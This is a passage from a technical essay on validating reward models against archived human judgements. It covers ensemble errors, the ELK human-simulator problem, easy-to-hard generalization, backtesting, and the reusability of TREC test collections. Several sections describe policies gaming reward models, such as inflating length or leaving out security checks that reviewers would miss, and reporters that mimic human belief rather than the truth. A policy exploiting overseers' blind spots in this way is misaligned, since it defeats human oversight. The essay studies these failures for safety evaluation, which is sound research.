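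Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models often share errors. Combining five reward models from different pretraining runs improved results. In best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the output chosen by the combination above the starting policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% when a single reward model chose. But after training policies against such a combination, they found five changes in the outputs that all its members had encouraged.

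In one case, the policy learned to give about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, so people had shown no preference for them. In another, summaries doubled in length, although the summaries that people preferred had been only slightly longer than the others. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

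Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that on outputs far from the training data, all the reward models extend the same patterns in the same wrong direction. The models then disagree little on the outputs where disagreement would be most useful as a warning.

Inspecting the highest-scoring outputs can catch such errors even when all the reward models agree. A team can sample outputs from its policy, sort them by score and measure simple features, such as length and the amount of lists, copied text and numbers. It can then compare the results with those for the preferred and rejected outputs in its archive. If a feature is very common in high-scoring outputs but past judges were indifferent to it, the reward model is probably rewarding it without good reason.

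This requires someone to think of the right features, and most serious faults are harder to count than lists. An invented citation looks the same as a real one until someone checks it. A difference from the archive also isn't always a fault, since the new outputs may contain more lists because users asked for them.

Examining a reward model's internal representations has similar limits. An ordinary reward model computes its score from a list of numbers that represents the prompt and output. If an output's numbers are far from those of every training example, the output is unfamiliar, which the scores alone may not reveal. But the distance doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, and measuring it requires access to the reward model's weights and training data.

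### Tasks with checkable answers

Some new outputs can be labelled reliably without human judges. A team can give its latest policy maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests, let a program mark the results, and check whether the reward model scores the correct outputs higher. Frick and colleagues built half of PPE this way. The program can label as many new outputs as the team needs, and the errors in them are ones the policy itself made. Such a test can also give an upper limit on the reward model's error rate, at least for that kind of task, which a count of disagreements cannot.

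Other uses are harder to cover. In *DualEval*, Li and colleagues compared two reward models' preferences with human votes on new prompts of different kinds. Their own reward model agreed with 87.5% of the votes on maths prompts but only 74.2% on everyday ones. A public Skywork model agreed with 70.8% and 59.6%. These gaps are uncertain by eight or nine points either way because there were only 120 maths pairs, but a team that had measured only maths would probably have overestimated both models' accuracy on everyday requests.

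Li and colleagues also used checkable tasks to stabilise a ranking of 18 language models. When they ranked the models only by reward-model scores on everyday prompts, the rankings from the two reward models had a correlation of just 0.25. For coding, maths and specialist knowledge, they combined the scores with right-or-wrong marks from existing tests. They gave each language model *i* an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub> and each question *q* a difficulty *b<sub>q</sub>* and a sharpness *a<sub>q</sub>*, and set the chance of success to

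$$\sigma\big(a_q(\theta_i-b_q)\big)$$

They fitted the same abilities to both kinds of evidence. The two reward models then led to rankings with correlations between 0.84 and 0.99.

Part of this agreement was guaranteed, because the marks were the same whichever reward model supplied the scores. The marks made the ranking of language models more stable but did not correct the reward models' errors. The method could help a team compare policies, but it gives little reason to trust a reward model's judgement of a particular open-ended answer.

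### Does passing many checks count for anything?

A reward model that passes many varied checks deserves more trust than an untested one, as long as bad reward models are more likely than good ones to fail those checks. This holds even if no single check is conclusive.

Suppose 50% of candidate reward models are sound, 30% are too sensitive to wording, and 20% share an error that no available check detects, such as favouring confident falsehoods. The sound models and those with the hidden error pass each check 95% of the time, and the wording-sensitive ones pass half the time, independently for each check. After one pass, the probability that a reward model is sound rises from 50% to 58%. After five passes it is 70%. More passes can't raise it above about 71%, because the checks can't distinguish sound models from those with the hidden error.

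Real checks also overlap, so each additional one adds less than this calculation suggests. Wu and colleagues' penalty used only paraphrases, but on Chat it also cut the accuracy lost to other rewrites from 15.9 points to 8.3. A reward model that has passed a paraphrasing test will therefore probably pass several others, and we would learn little from those later tests.

There is some evidence that a more consistent reward model is also more useful. In best-of-64 sampling and in training, outputs obtained with the penalty-trained reward model were judged better than those obtained with the standard one, winning up to 59% of comparisons. However, the judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases used in training, and Wu and colleagues note that human evaluation might give different results.

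The Safety results show that a more consistent reward model can be less accurate. The reward model with the penalty lost 5.8 points after rewriting, while the standard one lost 9.2. Yet the standard model was more accurate both before rewriting (84.6% against 78.9%) and after it (75.3% against 73.1%), so a team that chose on consistency alone would have picked the worse model. In an extreme case, a reward model that always preferred the longer output would pass most consistency tests that change only punctuation or spelling.

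To guard against this, a team can also make changes that should alter the verdict, such as inserting a false statement into the better output, and check that the reward model's verdict does change. RM-Bench's altered answers do this for facts that GPT-4o could plausibly get wrong. With such tests, fewer bad reward models pass everything, but the tests cover only faults that someone has thought to insert.

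How far to trust a reward model that passes every check therefore depends on how common the undetectable errors are, which was 20% in the example. A team could estimate that share from earlier reward models that passed the same checks and that people later judged on new outputs. Without such records, the team has no evidence for the 20% or for the 71% that depends on it.

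## Can past judgements validate verdicts on work that the judges could not have assessed?

An error can pass every check against an archive if the judges would have made the same error. Suppose a software company has kept 5,000 verdicts from its code reviewers, each recording which of two patches (proposed changes to a program) a reviewer judged better. The reviewers wanted tidy code without security holes, and they found every hole in the patches they compared. They have since left, and the company wants a reward model to compare patches from an AI system. Some of the new patches have holes that no reviewer would have found.

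Write *t* for a patch's tidiness, *h* for the number of holes in it and *v* for the number that a reviewer would find. Two possible reward models are

$$r_{\text{truth}} = t-3h \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{approval}} = t-3v$$

Every archived patch has *h* = *v*, so the truth model and the approval model give it the same score. The table shows one archived pair and one new pair.

| Patch | Tidiness | Holes | Holes a reviewer would find | Truth model | Approval model |
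|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Archived B | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| New A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New B | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Both models score A higher in the archived pair, but in the new pair the approval model gives the higher score to B, the patch with the hidden hole. The two models have the same accuracy, score gaps and calibration on the archived patches, so no statistic computed on those patches can reveal this difference. If leaving out a security check makes code tidier, a policy trained against the approval model will learn to leave it out wherever a reviewer wouldn't notice.

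Real reviewers also make mistakes, which makes the problem worse. If they overlooked a hole and chose the wrong patch in 100 of the 5,000 pairs, the approval model would score 100% on the archive and the truth model 98%. A team that chose by accuracy on the archive would pick the approval model.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge from the predicted footage whether the diamond is safe. But some sequences would fool the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

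A system that predicts the footage correctly must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider training an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply reliable answers only for simple situations, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. One, the direct translator, converts the system's internal information into an answer. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage. If the training answers contain no errors, the two have the same training loss. Any human mistake in those answers gives the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.

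The truth model resembles the direct translator, and the approval model resembles the human simulator. However, the diamond system is assumed to have information about the tampering, whereas a reward model may be unable to detect a hidden hole. It would then miss the hole even if training had given it the right target.

Better data can help. An engineer could plant subtle holes in some patches and label them, including holes that a reviewer would miss. The approval model would fail this test. But a reward model that penalises every hole a person could find with enough time would pass it and still miss holes that depend on facts no person knows.

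Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider giving the people AI assistants, or replacing the people's picture of the world with whichever one predicts the footage best. Each idea lets people label more situations, but for each the paper describes a reporter that fails in situations they still cannot label. The assistants might need far more computing power than the system they are meant to check. The picture that predicts best might contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond.

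Changing the training objective instead of the data has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could satisfy this by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage.

The argument shows that archive accuracy can't rule out the approval model, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems could break down soon afterwards with little warning. They also say it seems plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

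### When training and testing share the same judges

The approval model is an extreme case of the correlated failures that Casper and colleagues describe, because the same blind spots affect both the training and test labels. Suppose that after training, a reward model misses 10% of serious flaws, and that a test also misses 10%. If these misses are independent, 1% of serious flaws get past both, but if the model and the test miss the same flaws, 10% do. More tests by the same judges would not lower that figure.

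An example from Casper and colleagues shows how overlooking an action's value can reverse a preference. Actions of type A are worth 1, and judges always recognise this. Actions of type B are worth 10, but judges recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate them 0. They therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons. On held-out comparisons by the same judges, a reward model that always ranks A higher scores 60%, and one that always ranks B higher scores 40%. If judges overlook B's value independently, a majority vote of three prefers A about 65% of the time, so extra votes make the labels worse. Ratings would have worked better than comparisons here, because B's average rating is 4 and A's is 1.

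Labels from a program or from later events can break the correlation. Casper and colleagues recommend combining several safety measures whose failures are uncorrelated, but acknowledge that these may be hard to find.

A language model can also label data itself. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for school maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The labels don't copy human verdicts directly, but they could still reflect something other than the truth, such as what most people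 would say.

### Do scorers trained on easy tasks work on harder ones?

Researchers can study this question with hard tasks whose answers they know but keep out of training. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained reward models on solutions to level 1–3 problems, then used the models to score solutions to level 4–5 problems. Some reward models judged each step, some the final answer, and some both.

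Sun and colleagues first sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote on the final answer. Weighting each vote by the reward model's score gave better results than a plain majority vote, especially on the hard problems, so the reward models had kept some ability to recognise correct solutions. Best-of-N sampling did less well than weighted voting, which the researchers suggest may be a sign of overoptimisation.

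They then trained policies with PPO, using a step-by-step reward model, which was the only source of reward on the hard training problems. They ran the experiment with two collections of easy training solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath.

| Policy | PRM800K: easy problems | PRM800K: hard problems | MetaMath: easy problems | MetaMath: hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
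| PPO on easy problems, with known answers only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The best policy solved 34.0% of the test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on every level. But most of its improvement was on easy problems. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the gains on those amount to seven more solved with PRM800K and three more with MetaMath. Compared with PPO on known answers alone, the reward model and the extra problems added about two solved problems in each case, which could easily be chance.

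With another training method, an iterated form of DPO, training on all the problems instead of only the easy ones lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. Sun and colleagues chose the best version of each policy using validation problems with known answers at all five difficulty levels. A team that can't judge hard work would not have these answers for hard problems, so it would not know when to stop training.

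Results on programming were more encouraging. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory exercises and used it to choose among programs for harder problems. With a 34-billion-parameter model, choosing from 16 programs instead of taking one raised the share of fully correct answers from 3.3% to 10.7% on 300 interview-level problems. On 100 competition-level problems, the number of fully correct answers rose from zero to three.

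*Generalization Analogies* (2023) also found some transfer. A model tuned on easy Raven matrices, which are pattern puzzles, was right 75% of the time on much harder ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) argues that reward models trained on machine-checkable maths can generalise to answers that are hard to verify.

One reason to expect this is that checking a solution is often easier than producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three models to check the steps of their own solutions to very hard maths problems, with human annotators deciding which steps were right. A model nearly always judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right. That is a low standard, though, because a model could match it by approving every step without checking. If 60% of the steps were right, it would be correct on 60% of them.

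Most recent studies test models that solve problems, and these may transfer less well than models that score answers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), training on easy data gave 70 to 100% of the improvement that training on hard data gave. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six tests, divided each test into ten levels, and trained on one level at a time. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels, and at distant levels the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also reports that models trained on easier problems fail to generalise to harder ones.

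Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define difficulty. Earlier studies usually compared two or three broad levels, often based on human ratings, so their "hard" questions may have included many that were easy for a model.

New kinds of work are a further problem. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that nearly all the training methods it tested helped with larger problems of a familiar form, but transfer was harder when the same procedure appeared in a different form. An archive of short patches may therefore help the company check verdicts on long patches, but be less useful for design documents.

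### When truth competes with a more obvious pattern

A hard maths problem also poses a different challenge from a hidden security hole. Correct solutions to easy problems in the maths experiments were a good guide to what makes a hard solution correct, but in the approval model, a competing pattern explains the old verdicts equally well.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a pattern is present. They gave a model school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The methods they tested either used no labels or learned from very easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

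Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most of the methods when the prompt included somebody's belief. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Beliefs therefore affected accuracy much more than surface style did. Nearly all the methods sorted real political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

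This is evidence that a scorer's scores can reflect a belief or an allegiance instead of the truth, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with an ordinary reward model. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which answered without reasoning first, and they didn't test models fine-tuned on human verdicts. The larger model also did better in one important test, where a detector trained on the number comparisons ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter one.

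### Backtesting

A team can run a similar experiment on its own archive by backtesting, which means treating some past cases as if they had not yet happened and checking the reward model's verdicts on them against what people now know.

The simplest version removes the hardest tenth of the cases from the training data and measures how far accuracy falls on them. But the cases people found hardest may not be hard for the reward model. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty ratings with human measures such as school grade, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero, some were negative, and the highest was 0.56. A better version sorts the cases twice, once by how hard they were for people and once by how often other models get them wrong, and checks for a decline in both.

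This test still uses only cases that the judges felt able to decide, and their verdicts on the hardest ones are probably the least reliable. An archive with judges of different skill allows a stronger test. If senior reviewers sometimes overruled junior ones, the company can train a reward model on the junior verdicts alone and check whether its verdicts match the seniors' where the two groups disagreed. A model that had learned to predict junior approval would match the juniors' verdicts instead. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests studying tasks like this, which an expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot.

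The most informative cases are those where later facts showed the original verdict was wrong. Say the company can now settle 400 of its old pairs because engineers have since discovered new kinds of hole and searched both patches for them. The reviewers were right on 360 pairs and wrong on 40. The truth model would be right on all 40, and the approval model on none.

A real reward model will fall in between. Suppose it is right on 342 of the 360 pairs that the reviewers got right, and on 24 of the 40 that they got wrong. Its accuracy is 91.5%, against the reviewers' 90%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The reward model and the reviewers disagree on 42 pairs, and the reward model is right on 24 of them. Two equally good judges would split 42 disagreements at least that unevenly about 44% of the time.

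The reward model's 24 correct verdicts suggest that it isn't just copying the reviewers, because a copy with a 5% rate of random slips would have been right on only about two of the 40 pairs. It might still copy them on easy pairs and guess on hard ones. If it guessed on the 40 pairs that the reviewers got wrong and on 36 hard pairs that they got right, it would be right on about 20 of the first group and wrong on about 18 of the second, which is close to the actual results. The company should therefore check whether the 18 errors fall mostly on hard pairs.

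A backtest can mislead if the reward model's base model was trained on text about the discoveries, because the reward model may then recall the answer. The company should therefore use holes that became known after the base model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. For the same reason, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes using research completed after the cutoff, which supplies difficult questions with known answers.

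Users run the chosen patches and never see the rejected ones, so people mostly discover flaws in the patches that the reviewers preferred. A reward model that simply reversed the reviewers' verdicts would score well on a test made up only of these discoveries. The test therefore also needs verdicts that turned out to be right.

A backtest covers only mistakes that somebody eventually found. Good results make it much less likely that a reward model is simply copying the old judges. But the model could get those results by predicting what a more careful reviewer would say, and still miss every flaw that no reviewer could find.

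### Is there a fact about what the absent judges would have said?

Whether a patch has a security hole doesn't depend on what the reviewers would have thought, but other new questions may have no settled answer. Suppose the AI system starts writing code that nobody can read, together with a computer-checked proof that it has no security holes. It may not be settled whether the reviewers would have approved this code, because they always preferred code that was both safe and readable, and they left before anyone had to choose between the two.

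If we mean the judges' actual judgement, we are asking what they would have said in a normal review, with their usual knowledge and time. They would probably have rejected code they couldn't follow. That question has a reasonably definite answer, or at least an answer with a definite probability, though nobody can now observe it.

The reviewers' informed judgement is what they would have said after learning what the proof guarantees, and it could well be approval. This judgement is less definite, because someone has to decide which facts to include and how well the reviewers should understand them.

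The reviewers' reflective judgement is what they would have concluded after also working out why they valued readability. Some might have decided that it was only a means to safety, and others that people should never depend on code they can't understand. If they had never considered this, their conclusion might have depended on which argument they heard first or whom they talked to. In the *TASTE* study, discussion did not bring the views of researchers in separate groups closer together. Casper and colleagues also note that people's preferences depend on context and change over time. There may then be no single conclusion that the reviewers would have reached, and a larger archive of the same kind would not change that.

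Which reward model is correct also depends on the choice between these readings. The approval model is right about the reviewers' actual judgement, even on patches with hidden holes, because they would have approved those patches. It is wrong only if the company wants their informed judgement. For new kinds of work, the claim that a reward model "agrees with our reviewers" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies actual or informed judgement.

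Christiano, Cotra and Xu avoid most of this difficulty by considering only clear questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A reward model in use can't avoid it, because it scores every output, and its scores may not show when a question has no settled answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions and looked for methods that gave confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. For every method that worked without labels on the task itself, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean equally confident scores on both. They acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic.

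A team can look for questions the archive doesn't settle by training several reward models on it. If the models all fit the archive but give opposite verdicts on unreadable code, the archive probably doesn't settle whether code should be readable. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it does, since the models may share a bias. If the archive doesn't settle the question, someone with authority over the code today has to decide it, and the company shouldn't present that decision as the old reviewers' view.

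### How higher stakes change the evidence required

Higher stakes require more test cases, because ruling out rarer errors takes more verdicts. They can also require a different kind of evidence. The truth model and the approval model predict the same archived verdicts, so agreement with the archive doesn't change their relative probabilities. A company that starts 80% confident that it has the truth model will still be 80% confident after five million matching verdicts.

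Whether 80% is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that approving a sound patch gains the company 1 unit and approving one with a hidden hole loses *L* units. Approval is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a hidden hole is below

$$\frac{1}{1+L}$$

Suppose the remaining 20% splits into a 15% chance that the reward model copies the old reviewers and a 5% chance that it copies a more careful reviewer who would also miss the new holes. In either case, 10% of the patches it approved would have hidden holes, whereas the truth model would approve none with holes. The overall chance that an approved patch has a hidden hole is then 20% of 10%, or 2%.

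Suppose a backtest rules out a copy of the old reviewers. The chance of a more careful copy then rises to 5/85, or about 6%, and the chance of a hidden hole falls to 0.6%.

| Loss from a hidden hole (*L*) | Highest acceptable chance of a hole | Archive only (2%) | Archive and backtest (0.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | approve | approve |
| 100 | 1.0% | do not approve | approve |
| 500 | 0.2% | do not approve | do not approve |

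At the lowest stakes, the company can rely on the archive and its initial confidence. At the middle level, it also needs the backtest. At the highest, it needs a check that can find holes no reviewer would, such as a program that proves a whole class of them is absent. The archive also cannot confirm the initial 80%, which is itself a judgement, and the decision depends more on that figure as the stakes rise.

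The company could also reduce the loss by releasing each patch to a few users first. If that cut the loss from 500 units to 100, the evidence from the backtest would be enough. But a gradual release helps only if somebody would notice the damage. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways that people would miss. Nobody could compare its verdicts with the truth, so its failures might go unnoticed until one was catastrophic.

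## How long do archived judgements stay usable, and what must an archive contain?

Search researchers have tested systems against archived human judgements since the 1960s. In their experience, an archive can be used to rank systems reliably for decades. The judgements of individual results are less dependable, and the archive can be misleading when a new system returns results that no judge assessed.

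### How a test collection works

A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and human labels for which documents are relevant to which query. Nobody can label every document for every query, so organisers use a shortcut called pooling:

1. Research groups run their systems on the queries and submit ranked lists of documents.
2. For each query, the organisers merge the top results from these lists, often the top ten, into a pool.
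3. An assessor labels the documents in the pool.
4. Later researchers run new systems on the same queries and score them with the stored labels. Standard scoring treats unlabelled documents as irrelevant.

Suppose two old systems, A and B, each returned five documents for a query. The assessor labelled the seven documents in the pool and found documents 1, 3, 4 and 6 relevant. A new system, C, returns three documents that nobody has labelled. Two of them, 8 and 9, are relevant.

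| System | Documents returned | Relevant according to the labels | Truly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% | 60% |
| C | 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 40% | 80% |

The best system comes last. All that the labels really show about C is that between 40% and 100% of its results are relevant.

Archives for reward models mostly contain pairs of outputs, so an unjudged output is missing from the test rather than counted as bad. These gaps arise because the judges only saw what older systems produced.

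Gaps in the labels matter more when more of the unlabelled results are good. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) points out that most collections are older than neural search systems, which might find relevant documents that keyword systems missed. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) tested this on a collection from 1999. The researchers ran three neural models and two keyword baselines on it, and assessors judged the documents these systems found. Most of the newly found documents were irrelevant and the ranking of systems hardly changed, so the collection was still usable after more than 20 years.

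### When there is too much to label

A newer collection, from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) organised by the US standards institute NIST, did worse. TREC has a deep learning track for neural search, and in 2021 its organisers enlarged the track's collection of passages almost 16-fold, to 138 million. Many queries then had so many relevant passages that the assessors ran out of time before finding most of them.

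*Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers tried to fix this the following year. They chose harder queries, had assessors label only passages instead of both passages and whole documents, and stopped giving them near-duplicates to label. For each query, an assessor labelled up to 100 passages from the pool. The organisers dropped the query if at least half of these were relevant or if none were. For the remaining queries, a classifier trained on the labels so far repeatedly selected more passages to label, usually 25 at a time.

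They accepted a query once the assessor had labelled at least 150 passages, of which more than three but fewer than 40% were relevant. If relevant passages have become rare even among the classifier's suggestions, few probably remain, so treating the unlabelled passages as irrelevant is fairly safe. The final collection has 76 queries and 24,004 labels, or about 316 per query. All 76 queries met the condition, whereas 17 did not in 2021.

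Craswell and colleagues conclude that the 2022 collection is reusable. Their evidence is indirect, because the 40% rule comes from simulations that left out some of the submitted results, and nobody had yet judged what later systems would find. The collection is reusable partly because the organisers dropped queries with too many relevant passages. An archive of answers to open-ended questions could rarely pass such a test, since a request for a short story has countless good answers.

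The organisers copied each label to all near-duplicates of the passage, which turned 24,004 labels into 386,416. For one query, a single "highly relevant" verdict became more than 42,000 labels. Overall scores barely changed, but anyone who counted the copies as independent verdicts would greatly overestimate how much judging people had done.

### Gaps in conversational search

In a conversation, systems can interpret the same request differently, so their results overlap less. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, measured the resulting gaps in the labels of two TREC collections. To simulate a team arriving after the labelling, they removed the labels of documents that only that team's systems had found. This left an average of about 18.6 unlabelled documents in the iKAT 23 collection and 7.6 in CAsT 22. The iKAT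 collection may have larger gaps because it pooled fewer systems (28 versus 38) and its conversations are personalised.

The gaps grew as conversations went on, and Abbasiantaeb and colleagues conclude that the collections are less reusable in later turns. But the gaps also contained fewer relevant documents in later turns, and the ranking of systems with gaps came closer to the ranking with full labels. On this evidence, the number of unjudged outputs alone is a poor measure of how much they distort the ranking.

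### Filling the gaps with a language model

If no assessor is available, a language model can label the missing documents. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) notes that some researchers use language models only for documents that people have not judged, which keeps all the human labels.

However, human and model labels may follow different standards. According to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), people labelled over 13% more documents irrelevant than a language model did in three years of TREC data, while the model labelled over 26% more documents perfectly relevant. In the small example, a lenient model might label documents 8, 9 and 10 relevant. System C would then score 100% instead of its true 80%, and systems with more gaps would gain more from the model's leniency.

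Abbasiantaeb and colleagues removed one system's unique labels at a time, used a model to fill the gaps, and checked how far the system moved in the ranking. Systems with more gaps moved further when the model was GPT-3.5, but systems stayed close to their original positions when it was Llama 3.1.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute this to Llama's better agreement with people, but their own figures contradict that. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When prompted with one example, as in the gap-filling test, Llama had a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.06, while GPT-3.5 reached 0.24 to 0.29. A version of Llama fine-tuned on human labels reached 0.62 to 0.73, but they didn't use it to fill gaps. Perhaps the prompted Llama called roughly the right share of documents relevant without correctly identifying which ones were. Its labels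 would then put a system in about the right place but be useless for judging any particular document.

If many of a new system's results lack judgements, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues advise having GPT-3.5 relabel the whole pool, so that every system is judged by the same standard. This worked well for ranking, and on iKAT 23 the order of the ten best systems matched the human order on their main measure. However, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites evidence that language-model labels agree less well with human ones on the best systems, which are the ones researchers most want to compare.

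Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of language-model labels for queries from TREC 2023. Many sets produced system rankings similar to those from human labels, but the sets differed in how generous their labels were. Rahmani and colleagues also describe two more serious objections. The first is that the same model might both produce a ranking and grade it. The second is that researchers have already gamed such labels by building a search system with the same method that produced them. That system scored consistently better on those labels than on human ones.

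Ian Soboroff of NIST argues against using language models to label relevance in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that language-model labels often agree closely with human ones and largely preserve comparisons between systems, but it lists concerns about bias and transparency.

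Both sides could be right, since an automatic labeller can rank ordinary systems well and still fail on a system that exploits its weaknesses. A policy trained against a reward model is more like the system that exploits the labeller, so automatic labels are riskier for testing reward models than for comparing ordinary search engines. A team that fills gaps with automatic labels should at least mark which labels came from a model and report results with and without them.

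### Can the labels themselves expire?

Even a collection without gaps might lose value if later systems learn the habits of its assessors. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) examines the 2019 collection of the TREC deep learning track, which many researchers had used to develop and compare systems. Eight retrieval researchers regraded documents for 43 queries on the original four-grade scale, with two people per query. They regraded every document that the first assessors had considered at least related to the query, and a sample of the irrelevant ones.

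The old and new grades overlapped by only 0.15, on a scale where 1 means all grades match. An older study of relevant-or-not labels had found an overlap of 0.36. Yet the ranking of systems barely changed. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of systems, was 0.897, so about 5% of pairs swapped places. Averaging scores over 43 queries probably hides much of the disagreement about single documents. This averaging doesn't help a reward model that approves outputs one by one.

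Parry and colleagues also estimated how high a system can sensibly score. The usual measure gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. If the document in position *i* has grade *g<sub>i</sub>*, the measure adds up

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and divides by the highest possible total, so that a perfect ranking scores 1. They sorted the documents by the new annotators' average grades and scored this ranking against the original labels. It got 0.81, while the best current systems get 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scores well above 0.81 may be fitting the first assessors' particular views.

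That ceiling is only a rough warning, because its margin of error is about 0.05 either way and a larger panel's average might score higher than the average of two people.

The evidence that systems have already fitted the old labels is also mixed. Some systems based on large language models dropped in the ranking under the new grades. GPT-4o fell significantly when it reordered results from a keyword system, but Parry and colleagues think this is most likely because it is sensitive to the order of the documents it receives. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on a larger one's rankings, often rose. The new annotators also worked under different conditions from the first assessors, so the study can't separate the effect of the labels' age from the effect of new judges.

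An archive should record what the judges were trying to decide. The 2019 queries had no descriptions of what the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined the sibling of a patient and the other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms. Their grades agreed little better than chance. For "do goldfish grow", some annotators rejected passages that only called the goldfish "it", and others accepted them. Both readings are reasonable, and clearer instructions would have settled which one to use.

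### An archive for checking a judge of AI research

PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. A rubric splits each paper into many small requirements, and a language model marks each one as met or unmet. To check this judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, an archive in which people marked replication attempts for five papers against the same rubrics.

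The judge they adopted, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines two kinds of error. If *TP* is the number of met requirements that the judge approves, *FP* the number of unmet ones it approves and *FN* the number of met ones it rejects, then

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

JudgeEval avoids the problem of the goldfish query because every stored verdict answers a narrow written question. Developers can also test a new judge on it without hiring anyone. But the judge has to grade the work of AI agents, and some of JudgeEval's replication attempts are instead modified versions of the original researchers' code.

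This matters even if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose a judge approves 90% of met requirements and 15% of unmet ones. If a submission meets 60% of its requirements, the judge approves 60% (54% that are met and 6% that are unmet), which matches the true score. If a submission meets only 20%, the judge approves 30% (18% met and 12% unmet) and overstates the score by half. The judge's F1 on the weaker submission, averaged over met and unmet requirements, would still be 0.81.

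A team that knew both approval rates could correct the second score, but it can't calculate those rates from F1 alone. An archive for auditing judges should therefore include weak and strong work by AI systems and keep the individual verdicts, so later users can compute both rates for the kind of work they have.

### What public preference archives record

The best-known archives of human preferences record very different things. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected HH-RLHF at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Chatbot Arena's operators released a log of about 1.8 million votes in August 2024. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built PRISM by asking 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score the answers.

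| | HH-RLHF preference pairs | Chatbot Arena vote log | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Full text of both conversations | No text, only model names and features such as length | Full text |
| Verdict | Chosen or rejected | A, B, tie or both bad | Scores from 1 to 100 |
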